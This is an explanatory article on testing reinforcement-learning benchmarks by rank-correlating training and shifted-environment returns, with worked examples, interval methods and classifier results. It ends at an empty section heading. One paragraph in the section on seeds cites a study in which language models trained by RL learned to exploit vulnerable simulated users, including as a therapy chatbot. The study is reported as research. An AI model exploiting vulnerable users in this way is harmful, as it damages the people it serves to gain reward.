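# Rank correlation between training-distribution and shifted-distribution returns as a test of reinforcement-learning benchmarks

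## What is being compared and how to read the result

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts in an *environment*, such as a video game or a physics simulator. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The agent's *return* is the total reward it collects in an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Researchers score an agent by averaging its return over many episodes.

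A *benchmark* is a standard set of environments and a standard way of scoring that let different groups compare their agents. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that popular RL benchmarks such as Atari games test a policy in exactly the environment where it learned. Conditions in real use rarely match training that closely. Someone who picks the agent with the best benchmark score wants to know whether it will still beat the others when the lighting, the floor or the robot's own body changes.

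One way to find out is to train many agents, score each in the training setting and again in the changed one, and calculate how closely the two rankings of the agents agree. This measure is called a rank correlation. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) call much the same quantity "predictive validity" in their work on language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans and uses tools.

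### A walker with longer legs

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker. According to *dm_control* (2020), nearly all the suite's tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns on those tasks fall between 0 and 1,000. A return of 1,000 is usually unattainable, but a return below 800 is clearly sub-optimal.

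Suppose six agents learn to walk with the standard body. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) gives the walker's standard thigh length as 0.225 and varies it between 0.1 and 0.5. A tester then draws thigh lengths from the top of that range, 0.35 to 0.5, and runs the same six policies again without further training.

The first test is *in-distribution* (ID) because its environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. The second is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) because its environments differ from the training environments in a stated way, here the longer thigh. This difference is the *distribution shift*.

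Each agent therefore has two scores. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, write the expected return of a policy π as

J(π; P, r) = E[ r₁(s₁, a₁) + r₂(s₂, a₂) + … + r_T(s_T, a_T) ]

where s is the state of the environment, a the action, r the reward function, T the length of the episode and P the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which one state leads to the next. E stands for the average over chance, both in the policy and in the environment. The notation is a useful reminder that a return belongs to a policy in an environment and never to the policy alone. J_ID is this quantity averaged over the training distribution of environments, and J_OOD is the same quantity averaged over the shifted one.

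### What can shift

Thigh length is one of many things a tester could have changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split a single step of interaction into the parts that generate it:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here o is the observation, s′ is the next state, and the vertical bar means "given". Any factor on the right can differ between training and test.

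The factor p(s) covers starting states. A walker that always began upright in training might begin the test lying on its back. The factor p(o | s) covers observations, which change when a camera moves or a sensor becomes noisy, even though the body is the same. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) tests a related difficulty by adding visual variation irrelevant to the task. The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), change when the same action in the same state has a different effect, as with a longer thigh or stiffer joints. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm* raises the walker's joint damping from 0.1 to as much as 10. Rewards shift when the test scores a different behavior, such as running instead of walking. Wibowo and colleagues add the way a machine carries out the policy, p(a | s, o), since running a trained network at lower numerical precision can alter its actions.

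The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of convention. Wibowo and colleagues treat noise added to an agent's actions as a change in dynamics, while Chen and colleagues put action shifts in a separate category. Wibowo and colleagues also count a new static background as a change of starting state, because the scene is set before the first step, though many readers would expect it to count as a change in observations. The labels matter less than a full description of the change, including its size. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) provides software wrappers that add difficulties to Control Suite tasks and let the experimenter adjust the size of each one.

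*Robustness* is how well an agent keeps performing under a given shift, so a policy can be called robust only with respect to a named shift. Wibowo and colleagues cite a simulated running robot whose return falls from 5,751 to 901 when the tester adds noise to its observations, but only to 3,790 when the tester adds noise of the same nominal size to its actions. Chen and colleagues found, over 273 test configurations, that the shift a training method targets does not reliably predict where the method does well.

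### Ranks, and two ways to compare them

Returns from two environments are often not on the same scale. The shifted task might have longer episodes, a different reward function or a lower best possible score, any of which would make a drop from 900 to 600 hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues point out that when the training and test reward functions are not comparable, the size of the difference between training and test return may be uninformative.

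Rank correlation depends only on the order of the agents, which stays the same if every OOD return is multiplied by ten or replaced by its logarithm. *TRACE* (2026) uses rank correlation to check predictions of task difficulty because its method relies on relative order. Pearson correlation, which is computed on the returns themselves, stays the same when the units change, but not when a transformation such as the logarithm stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

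Comparing ranks also suits the way people choose models. They commonly choose a model by its rank in a list of scores, as *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) argues for image classifiers, so it makes sense to judge the scores by the ranking they produce. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reasons similarly about policies trained on recorded data, where the available score only estimates true performance. The estimate need not equal the true performance, as long as the two correlate well.

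*Spearman's rho* (ρ) is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. With n agents and no ties it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an agent's ID rank and its OOD rank, and Σ means "add up over all agents". It runs from −1, for a fully reversed order, to 1, for the same order.

*Kendall's tau* (τ) works with pairs of agents. A pair whose order under one score is the opposite of its order under the other is a *rank reversal*. Again without ties,

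τ = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

and the denominator is the number of pairs. Both formulas need a correction when agents tie.

Here are invented returns for the six walkers:

| Agent | J_ID | ID rank | J_OOD | OOD rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 1 | 300 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 940 | 2 | 620 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 900 | 3 | 280 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 850 | 4 | 600 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
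| E | 700 | 5 | 450 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 500 | 6 | 200 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 22)/(6 × 35) = 1 − 132/210 = 0.37.

Tau is calculated from pairs of agents, and six agents make 15 pairs. Agent A beats B, D and E in training but loses to all three with the longer thigh, and the same happens to C against D and E. These five pairs reverse and the other ten keep their order, so τ = (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33.

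Tau is easier to interpret than rho. For two of these agents chosen at random, the one with the higher ID return is also the better one under the shift with probability (1 + τ)/2, which here is two in three. Rho has no such simple interpretation. It uses squared rank differences, so an agent that moves a long way affects it strongly. A's fall from first to fourth contributes 9 of the 22 in the sum of squared differences.

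Neither coefficient measures how far apart the agents' returns were. A leads B by 10 points in training and E leads F by 200, but each lead counts as one place. A 10-point lead could easily be due to which episodes the tester ran, so a small reordering at the top may not reflect a real difference between the agents.

### What the value means for someone choosing an agent

When rho is close to 1, choosing agents by ID score is sensible because those near the top of the benchmark are mostly also near the top under this shift. A lab that cannot test every agent in the changed environment therefore loses little by using the benchmark ranking.

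A value near zero means that, across this set of agents, the ID order does not generally predict the OOD order. The benchmark may still measure something useful, such as the ability to walk with the standard body, but it doesn't help identify which agents will do well with a longer thigh. Anyone who needs an agent for that body has to test with longer thighs. A value near zero can also come from having too few agents, or from a *ceiling effect*, in which most agents score too close to the maximum to be ranked reliably. Patel and colleagues report a rho of −0.13 between public and hidden rankings in one track of an agent competition, but with only 13 teams they could not distinguish it from zero.

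If rho is clearly negative, the benchmark is misleading, because agents that rank higher in training tend to rank lower after the shift. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of how a single agent could contribute to such a result. Three agents face a steadily worsening shift, and the one that starts with the highest return ends with the lowest, apparently because it has overfitted to its training environment. Still, a negative rho is not a good reason to deploy the worst agent on the benchmark. The pattern holds for the agents in the sample, and an agent that never learned the task is unlikely to do well when the task gets harder.

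Wibowo and colleagues tabulate returns for seven methods that learn to control a simulated robot arm from images, first with the original background and then with a changed one. Rho between the two columns is −0.21. DrQ-v2 has the highest training return, about 461, but drops to 48 with the changed background and ranks last. PIE-G ranks fourth in training, with about 436, and first with the changed background, with 305. The negative sign is weak evidence of an inverse relationship, because Wibowo and colleagues read the training returns off published graphs and the top three are within two points of one another. Reordering those three alone could put rho anywhere between −0.32 and 0.04. Still, these figures give no reason to choose a method for the new background by its training return.

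Most cases are less clear-cut. For the six walkers, rho is 0.37, a weak positive correlation, yet the agent ranked first by ID return, A, returns only 300 under the shift, while an agent picked at random would return 408 on average. The positive correlation comes entirely from F, which is last in both rankings. Without F, rho drops to −0.10 and tau to 0. The benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out F but not for choosing among the other five. Any coefficient describes a *population of agents*, the particular set used to compute it, and adding or removing one weak agent can change it substantially.

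For this reason it helps to report how much return a choice would lose alongside the correlation. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses *regret at k*, which is the true value of the best agent in the whole set minus the highest true value among the k agents with the highest selection scores. For the walkers, with J_OOD as the true value, regret at 1 is 620 − 300 = 320. Regret at 2 is zero, because B is second on the ID list. A tester who tried the top two agents with the longer thigh would have found the best one, despite the low correlation.

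### Rank is not level

Suppose four new agents have ID returns of 900, 800, 700 and 600, and returns of 90, 70, 50 and 30 with the longer thigh. The order is the same, so rho is 1 and the benchmark has ranked the agents perfectly, even though none of them can walk with the longer thigh.

Another four agents have ID returns of 950, 940, 930 and 920 and OOD returns of 915, 900, 925 and 910. The OOD ranks are 2, 4, 1 and 3, the squared rank differences add up to 10, and rho is 1 − 60/60 = 0. Tau is also 0. A correlation near zero is harmless here because all four agents still walk well, and their returns are so close that it hardly matters which one a buyer picks.

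Outside this toy example, scores often fall while the order stays stable. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, later found a strong correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across many classifiers and shifts. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, regraded the work of 30 coding agents with stricter tests. The agents lost 14.56 points on average, and rho between the old and new rankings was 0.82. Despite this fairly high correlation, the leader dropped to fifth place.

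The correlation therefore tests whether a benchmark's ranking is informative about a shift, not how robust the agents are. Measuring robustness requires the OOD returns themselves, and perhaps the drop from one score to the other, J_ID − J_OOD, which Kirk and colleagues call the generalisation gap. The gap can mislead on its own, because an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, its return being low even without the shift. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how traffic will move, avoids this problem by scoring each model twice, once against a naive baseline and once against a counterpart trained without the shift. Among the six walkers, E loses 250 points to the longer thigh and B loses 320, so E looks more robust by the gap alone, but B's return with the longer thigh is still 620 and E's is only 450.

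## Estimating the correlation from a finite set of agents

Six walkers are too few to guide the choice of an agent. Their rho was 0.37, and the usual 95% interval runs from −0.65 to 0.92, so the benchmark could rank agents almost perfectly for the longer thigh or mostly backwards. The tester wants to know the correlation across the whole population from which the agents come, such as every walker that a lab might train with its usual methods. A small sample can miss that value by chance. Noisy scores or the wrong mixture of agents can also bias the estimate.

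### The procedure

1. Choose the population of agents. It should resemble the set from which someone will later have to choose, so a lab that picks among finished policies from several algorithms should sample finished policies from several algorithms. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, study ways of predicting how well image classifiers will do on shifted data. They note that some earlier work computed correlations only among models with the same architecture, and mostly got values above 0.95. Their own comparison mixes architectures, as a real pool of models would, and many of its correlations are far lower, although it also covers more kinds of shift.

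2. Fix the shifts, their sizes and the scoring rule before looking at any OOD return. A tester who tries twenty shifts and reports the most striking one will usually have something striking to report. Patel and colleagues, in their proposal to judge leaderboards by predictive validity, set four conditions in advance and undertake to publish their position as refuted if the conditions fail. One is that rho must come out below 0.85 for at least two of three kinds of shift. The scoring rule matters too. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, recomputed the final ranking of a contest for language-model agents under 80 combinations of two scoring choices. The official winner stayed first in only 44% of them.

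3. Score each agent on separate ID and OOD episodes. Neither set should include the episodes that the lab used to pick settings or a stopping point, because a score that won a selection is partly luck. The two sets also need their own random starting states. If an agent gets the same lucky starts in both, its two scores rise together and the correlation goes up for reasons unrelated to skill.

4. Compute rho for each shift on its own. An average over longer thighs and noisy sensors may describe neither.

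5. Attach an interval to each rho, and publish the scatter plot of J_OOD against J_ID with it.

The contest shows why the third step matters. Its organisers reran each team's best public submission on hidden scenarios, and the mean score in the planning track fell by 11.3 points. Part of the fall is probably due to selecting submissions whose public scores were high partly by luck, and part to the move to types of equipment that the agents had not encountered before. Running the selected submissions on new scenarios of the same kind as the public ones would have separated the two effects.

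### Few agents

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the errors around a high value are lopsided. The standard remedy is the Fisher transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 until the errors are roughly symmetrical. The tester adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two ends back to correlations. For Pearson's r the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of agents. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses a slightly larger value, which Bonett and Wright studied and which suits rho better:

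standard error of z ≈ √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3))

For a sample rho of 0.6 this gives the following intervals:

| Agents | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.11 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.17 to 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.36 to 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.49 to 0.69 |

The width of the interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of agents, so halving it takes about four times as many agents. Small samples like those near the top of the table are common where testing is expensive. For instance, a well-known comparison of a navigation simulator with a real robot used nine models.

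Another way to get an interval is the *bootstrap*. The tester draws n agents at random from the sample, with replacement, recomputes rho, repeats this thousands of times and keeps the middle 95% of the values. For the 13 teams in the execution track of the contest, whose rho was −0.13, Patel and colleagues got a bootstrap interval of roughly −0.64 to 0.45, compared with −0.64 to 0.46 from the formula above. The planning track had 20 teams and a rho of 0.69, but the upper end of its interval is at about the 0.85 threshold.

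Statisticians disagree about how accurate the formula is. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* cites findings that the formula's intervals are fairly accurate. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, cite work showing that approximations of this type are inaccurate, and they derive standard errors that a tester can estimate from the data. The formula is good enough for deciding how many agents to train, but their estimator or a bootstrap is safer for a published interval.

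No method will make a correlation estimated from ten agents reliable, though. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) reports simulations in which the true correlation was known. With samples of ten and true correlations of 0.5 or less, the average 95% bootstrap interval for rho was wider than 1 in nearly every case, which is more than half the possible range of −1 to 1. The intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time only when samples reached about 50.

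Switching to Kendall's tau does not help either, although its intervals look narrower. When the two rankings are unrelated, tau's standard error is two-thirds of rho's in large samples, but Pohle and colleagues point out that tau itself is then also two-thirds of rho.

### Noisy scores

An agent's measured return is an average over a limited number of episodes, so it differs from the agent's true expected return. This noise randomly changes the agents' ranking and pulls the correlation towards zero, which statisticians call *attenuation*.

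How strong the effect is depends on the *reliability* of each score, meaning the share of the variance among measured returns that comes from real differences between agents:

reliability = (variance of true returns) / (variance of true returns + variance of the noise)

Suppose the true ID returns of a set of walkers have a standard deviation of 50, and the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 200 around each agent's mean. Averaging over 16 episodes reduces the noise to 200/√16 = 50, so the two variances are equal and the reliability is 0.5. With 64 episodes, the noise is 25 and the reliability is 0.8.

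If the noise in the two scores is independent, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(ID reliability × OOD reliability)

The relation is exact for Pearson's r in a large population and approximate for rho. If the true correlation is 0.9, the ID reliability with 16 episodes is 0.5 and the OOD reliability is 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.57. This value is low because 16 ID episodes are too few, but it could be misread as evidence that the benchmark is a mediocre guide to the shift. With 64 ID episodes, the observed correlation would rise to 0.72.

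More agents do not cure attenuation. A thousand walkers with 16 ID episodes each would give a very narrow interval around 0.57.

A tester can estimate a score's reliability by splitting each agent's episodes into two halves and correlating the half-scores across agents. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full score is 2h/(1 + h), so halves that correlate at 0.33 imply a reliability of about 0.5. Dividing the observed correlation between training and shifted scores by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. This estimate needs a wide interval because the reliabilities are themselves estimates, and it can exceed 1 when they are low. Running more episodes is better than applying this correction when the simulator takes little compute.

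Agents whose returns vary more need more episodes for the same precision. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, ran each trained policy 256 times in simulated environments with several kinds of noise and measured the spread of its returns by the median distance from the median. For a four-legged body with noise on its actions, this distance was about 119 for policies from SAC, a widely used algorithm that learns from the reward at each step. It was 0.87 for policies from an evolution strategy, which tries small variations on the policy and moves towards those with higher total reward. A tester who mixes such policies in one ranking should give the noisy ones more episodes, or at least check reliability separately for each algorithm.

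### A narrow range of scores

Testing on real hardware is slow, so a lab may send only its best agents to the OOD test. Selection of this kind lowers the correlation even if every score is exact. Suppose the relation between the two returns is linear, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. If selection on J_ID cuts the standard deviation of the ID returns to a fraction u of its former size, a correlation of r becomes

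r′ = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.3, r′ is 0.24/√0.4176, or about 0.37. The correlation is lower because there is less variation along the line, while the slope of the line and the scatter around it have not changed.

Under the same formula, doubling the spread of ID returns would raise the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.94. A tester can easily double the spread by adding a few agents that barely learned the task. Walker F had this effect in the earlier example.

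Both values are valid, but they suit different decisions. The wide-range correlation is relevant to someone who has to weed out bad agents. Someone choosing among five finalists needs the correlation among agents as good as those finalists, and should not adjust it upwards to the wide-range value.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues calculate rho between a score that predicts a classifier's accuracy and its actual accuracy on shifted images. They then recalculate rho using only the models with the top 10% of predicted scores, or the top ten if there are fewer than 100 models. In one case, where most of the models are good, rho falls from 0.95 overall to 0.46 among the top models, as expected from restriction of range. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong, rho rises from 0.42 overall to 0.93 among the top models. Most models do badly on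 these photographs and their order is close to arbitrary, but the score ranks the few good ones well. The linear formula cannot reproduce this rise because it assumes equal scatter along the whole line.

Correlations among the top ten models are also based on a small sample. By the Fisher formula, a rho of 0.46 from ten models has a confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.85. Yu, Li and colleagues also report a cruder measure, the proportion of the predicted top models that are actually among the best, which is about 0.8 in both cases.

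### Ties at the ceiling

If the ID task is easy, many agents reach the same score and have no order among themselves. The usual convention is to give tied agents the average of the ranks they occupy and compute rho as Pearson's r on the resulting ranks. The shortcut formula with Σd² is incorrect when there are ties.

Suppose six of ten agents score the maximum ID return of 1,000 and the other four have distinct lower returns. The six share the average rank of 3.5. If the same four agents are again the worst under the shift, in the same order, and the six take the first six places, rho is 0.89 for all 720 possible orders of the six. A correlation that most readers would call very strong therefore contains no information about which of the six to choose.

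Three versions of Kendall's measure treat the ties differently. The six agents form 15 tied pairs, and the remaining 30 pairs all keep their order.

- The original tau divides by all 45 pairs and gives 0.67. It could not have reached 1 however well the rankings agreed.
- *Tau-b*, the version in most statistical software, divides by √(30 × 45) and gives 0.82.
- *Goodman–Kruskal's gamma* leaves tied pairs out altogether and gives 1.

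Pohle and colleagues prefer gamma because it is the only one of these coefficients that can always reach −1 and 1 when there are ties. That is a good reason to prefer it as a measure of association, but someone choosing an agent cares about the tied pairs, which gamma leaves out. A report of any of these coefficients should therefore include the number of distinct ID scores and the number of agents that share the best score.

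Scores can bunch at a ceiling well below the maximum. In the planning track that Patel, Shyalika and colleagues analyse, 20 teams produced only eight distinct public scores, and four teams shared the top score of 72.73%, which corresponds to 8 of the 11 public scenarios. The execution track had five distinct scores among 13 teams. With so many ties, the public ranking had little detail, regardless of how the hidden test changed it.

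Continuous returns rarely tie exactly, so twenty walkers with returns between 985 and 992 have distinct ranks, but most of those ranks depend on which episodes the tester ran. Low reliability is a sign of this problem. Running more episodes helps only if the walkers really differ in performance. If they don't, the tester needs a harder in-distribution task.

### Seeds are not independent agents

All the intervals so far assume that each agent is an independent draw from the population, but RL studies often break this assumption. Researchers usually train each *configuration*, an algorithm with particular settings, several times with different *seeds*, the numbers that start the random number generator. Twenty agents trained from one configuration share an algorithm, a network size and a learning rate, and they tend to succeed or fail together, so they are not independent draws.

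A rough formula gives the size of the problem. Let B_ID be the share of the variance in ID returns that lies between configurations and not among the seeds within them, and let B_OOD be the same share for OOD returns. With N agents in groups of m seeds, the effective number of independent agents is about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × B_ID × B_OOD)

The approximation is most accurate when the true correlation is near zero. Suppose a lab trains five configurations with twenty seeds each and both shares are 0.8. The hundred agents are then equivalent to 100/13.2, or between seven and eight, independent agents. For a rho of 0.6, the confidence interval based on this effective sample size is about −0.3 to 0.9, while the Fisher formula with n = 100 would give 0.44 to 0.72. Training fifty configurations with two seeds each would also take a hundred runs but would be equivalent to about 61 independent agents.

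The bootstrap handles this if the tester resamples whole configurations. For the first lab, the tester draws five configurations at random with replacement, so some may repeat and others may be missing, and takes all twenty seeds of each. The tester computes rho over the resulting hundred agents, repeats the draw several thousand times and keeps the middle 95% of the values. Five configurations allow only 126 different draws, so the interval will be crude, but it will at least be wide. To test whether the benchmark predicts performance better under one shift than under another, the tester can compute both correlations in every resample and find the interval for their difference. Comparing their separate intervals would be misleading because both correlations come from the same agents.

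Resampling the seeds while keeping the configurations fixed measures the uncertainty from training randomness but leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of configurations. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models by RL with three seeds each, then correlated properties of the models with how far each one learned to exploit vulnerable simulated users. When the model played a therapy chatbot, rho between general capability and exploitation was −0.63. Their bootstrap, which picked one seed per model and always kept the same 11 models, gave an interval from −0.66 to −0.33. The Fisher formula with n = 11, which allows for the choice of models, gives about −0.91 to 0.02. The effective sample size may be smaller than 11, since five of the models are different sizes of a single family, Qwen1.5. The estimate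 is probably so close to one end of the bootstrap interval because of attenuation, since a single seed is noisier than an average over three.

Separating the two levels is often more informative than adjusting the interval. To get the correlation *between* configurations, the tester averages the returns of each configuration's seeds and correlates the averages. For the correlation *within* configurations, the tester subtracts those averages from the individual returns and correlates what remains. For Pearson's r the two add up to the overall correlation in a simple way:

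r = r_between × √(B_ID × B_OOD) + r_within × √((1 − B_ID)(1 − B_OOD))

If both shares are 0.8, r_between is 0.9 and r_within is zero, the overall correlation is 0.72. A lab that saw only the 0.72 might use ID return both to choose an algorithm and to choose which of its twenty trained copies to install on the robot. The benchmark is a good guide to the algorithm but doesn't help in choosing among the copies. Seeds that score alike in training but differ under the shift are a case of *underspecification*, in which training admits many solutions with indistinguishable ID scores.

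### Pooling tasks and stages of training

The formula for r also explains a common way of getting an impressive correlation by accident. Benchmarks usually contain several tasks, and it is tempting to put every pair of scores from every task into one plot. Here are invented returns for four agents on two tasks:

| Task | Agent | J_ID | J_OOD | ID rank in task | OOD rank in task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
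| Easy | 1 | 900 | 710 | 1 | 2 |
| Easy | 2 | 880 | 650 | 2 | 4 |
| Easy | 3 | 860 | 740 | 3 | 1 |
| Easy | 4 | 840 | 680 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard | 1 | 300 | 140 | 1 | 3 |
| Hard | 2 | 280 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Hard | 3 | 260 | 110 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard | 4 | 240 | 170 | 4 | 2 |

Within each task, the squared rank differences sum to 10 and rho is exactly zero. When the tester ranks all eight rows together, the four easy rows take places 1 to 4 under both scores and the four hard rows take places 5 to 8. The squared differences then sum to 20, and rho is 1 − 120/504 = 0.76. This value reflects only that the easy task stays easier after the shift. With ten tasks of the same kind, each well separated from the next in difficulty, the pooled rho would be 0.99, although rho within each task would still be zero.

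The remedy is to compute rho within each task and then average. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues do this for image collections with several training and test domains, computing rho for each training-test pair and averaging the results. The individual values belong in the write-up too, since an average of zero can come from ten tasks with no correlation or from five with a strong positive correlation and five with a strong negative one.

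Half-trained agents have a similar effect. Researchers often save copies of a policy during training, and these *checkpoints* are easy to add to the sample. In the earlier example, rho was −0.10 for walkers A to E. Suppose we add a half-trained copy of each, and all five copies score below all five finished walkers in both tests, with the same ranks among themselves as the finished ones. The sum of squared rank differences doubles from 22 to 44, the number of agents doubles to ten, and rho rises to 1 − 264/990 = 0.73.

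The tester has mainly measured that training helps with both the standard thigh and the longer one. This is useful to someone deciding whether to continue training, but not to a buyer comparing finished walkers, for whom the relevant value is still −0.10. Checkpoints of one run are also at least as dependent as seeds of one configuration, so a resampling scheme has to keep each run's checkpoints together.

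### Correlating a score with its own drop

To see whether better agents lose more under a shift, testers sometimes correlate J_ID with the drop, J_ID − J_OOD. J_ID is part of both quantities, so they correlate even when the ID and OOD returns are unrelated. In that case, if the two returns have the same spread, the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

More generally, let r be the Pearson correlation between the two returns and k the standard deviation of the OOD returns divided by that of the ID returns. Then

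correlation of J_ID with the drop = (1 − k r) / √(1 + k² − 2 k r)

A shift that makes the task harder often narrows the range of returns. With r = 0.8 and k = 0.5, the formula gives 0.89. One could then conclude from the same set of agents both that the benchmark is a good guide to performance under the shift and that the best agents on the benchmark are the most fragile. Both conclusions describe the data correctly, but the second would mislead anyone who took it as a reason to pick a lower-scoring agent.

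Noise makes this worse, because a lucky ID score raises the measured drop by the same amount. Using separate ID episodes to estimate J_ID and the drop removes the shared noise, but both still include the agent's true ID return. Plotting J_OOD directly against J_ID avoids both problems.

### Rho, Pearson's r and R²

Many papers report Pearson's r or R², the share of the variance in one score that a straight-line fit on the other explains. With a single predictor, R² is the square of r. Yu, Li and colleagues chose rho as their main measure and give three examples in which R² and rho disagree. In each example, one score is an image classifier's accuracy after a shift, and the other is a score that predicts this accuracy without using the correct labels.

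| Predicting score | Test images | R² | rho | What the plot shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaNo | Real domain of OfficeHome | 0.912 | 0.475 | Several outliers with accuracy below 0.4 |
| MDE | Art domain of PACS | 0.881 | −0.911 | A nearly straight line that slopes downwards |
| Dispersion | Product domain of OfficeHome | 0.475 | 0.793 | A rising relation that is not a straight line |

In the first example, a handful of very weak models lie far from the rest, so a line through the two groups fits well regardless of the pattern within the main group. Rho is less sensitive to such outliers because the number of models limits how far apart two ranks can be, but outliers can still affect it, as walker F showed.

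The second example is the most likely to mislead someone who reads only R². A value of 0.88 looks like a reason to trust the ranking, but choosing the model with the highest score would mean choosing one of the worst. The problem comes from squaring, which removes the sign. Pearson's r would be about −0.94 here and, like rho, would show that the relationship is negative. For that reason alone, r is better than R² for summarizing whether one ranking predicts another.

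In the third example, the order is fairly stable although the relation is not a straight line, so the rho of 0.79 is more useful than r for choosing a model. This is common in RL, where ID scores can flatten out near their maximum while OOD returns keep rising, and the curve would lower r.

Unlike rho, Pearson's r is useful when a lab needs to predict the OOD return itself, for instance to decide whether a walker's return will stay above 600 with the longer thigh. This prediction requires a fitted relation on the original scale and a measure of its errors. R² is a reasonable start, provided outliers are not responsible for its value. Rho also ignores how far apart the agents' returns are. Some robotics studies add the mean maximum rank violation, which weights a reversal by the difference in real performance between the two policies.

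## Image classifiers: a strong correlation and the dispute over its meaning

Plotting shifted scores against ordinary ones is best known from research on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier's score is its *accuracy*, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. Researchers have trained thousands of classifiers for such plots and have mostly found a strong positive correlation, but they disagree about what it means. Some consider it a good sign about the classifiers, while others suspect that the shifted test failed to test the weakness it was supposed to expose.

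### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and random forests to large neural networks. They varied the architecture, settings, random seed and amount of training data, then measured each model's accuracy on a test set from the training distribution and on a shifted one. Some shifted sets were attempts to re-create the original, such as CIFAR-10.2 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Others used pictures from a different source, or the original pictures with artificial fog or extra brightness. Two came from practical applications, satellite imagery and wildlife cameras.

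| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Extra brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW-WILDS) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
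| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam-WILDS) | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam-WILDS) | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

These R² values come from straight-line fits on transformed axes. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a relation that is straight in the middle of the scale has to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore replaced each accuracy with its *probit*, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a few percentage points near 100% span much more of the axis than the same number near 50%. The transformation preserves order, so it leaves rho unchanged.

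This pattern is called *accuracy on the line*. Accuracy usually falls after the shift, so the line differs from the diagonal, but ID accuracy predicts the size of the fall. Earlier theory had only limited that size, with inequalities of the form |acc_ID − acc_OOD| ≤ d, where d is a distance between the two distributions. These bounds allowed two models with the same ID accuracy to have different OOD accuracies, as long as both were within d of it.

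Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or giving it less data moved it along the line. Networks trained on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 still fitted the line for CIFAR-10.2, with an R² of 0.99. Including such a wide range of models also raises the correlation. If a buyer is choosing among models with only a tenth of the original spread, the range formula given earlier reduces an R² of 0.997 in the whole population to a correlation of about 0.88 among those models. An R² of 0.940, only slightly lower, leaves a correlation of 0.37.

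### Where the line breaks

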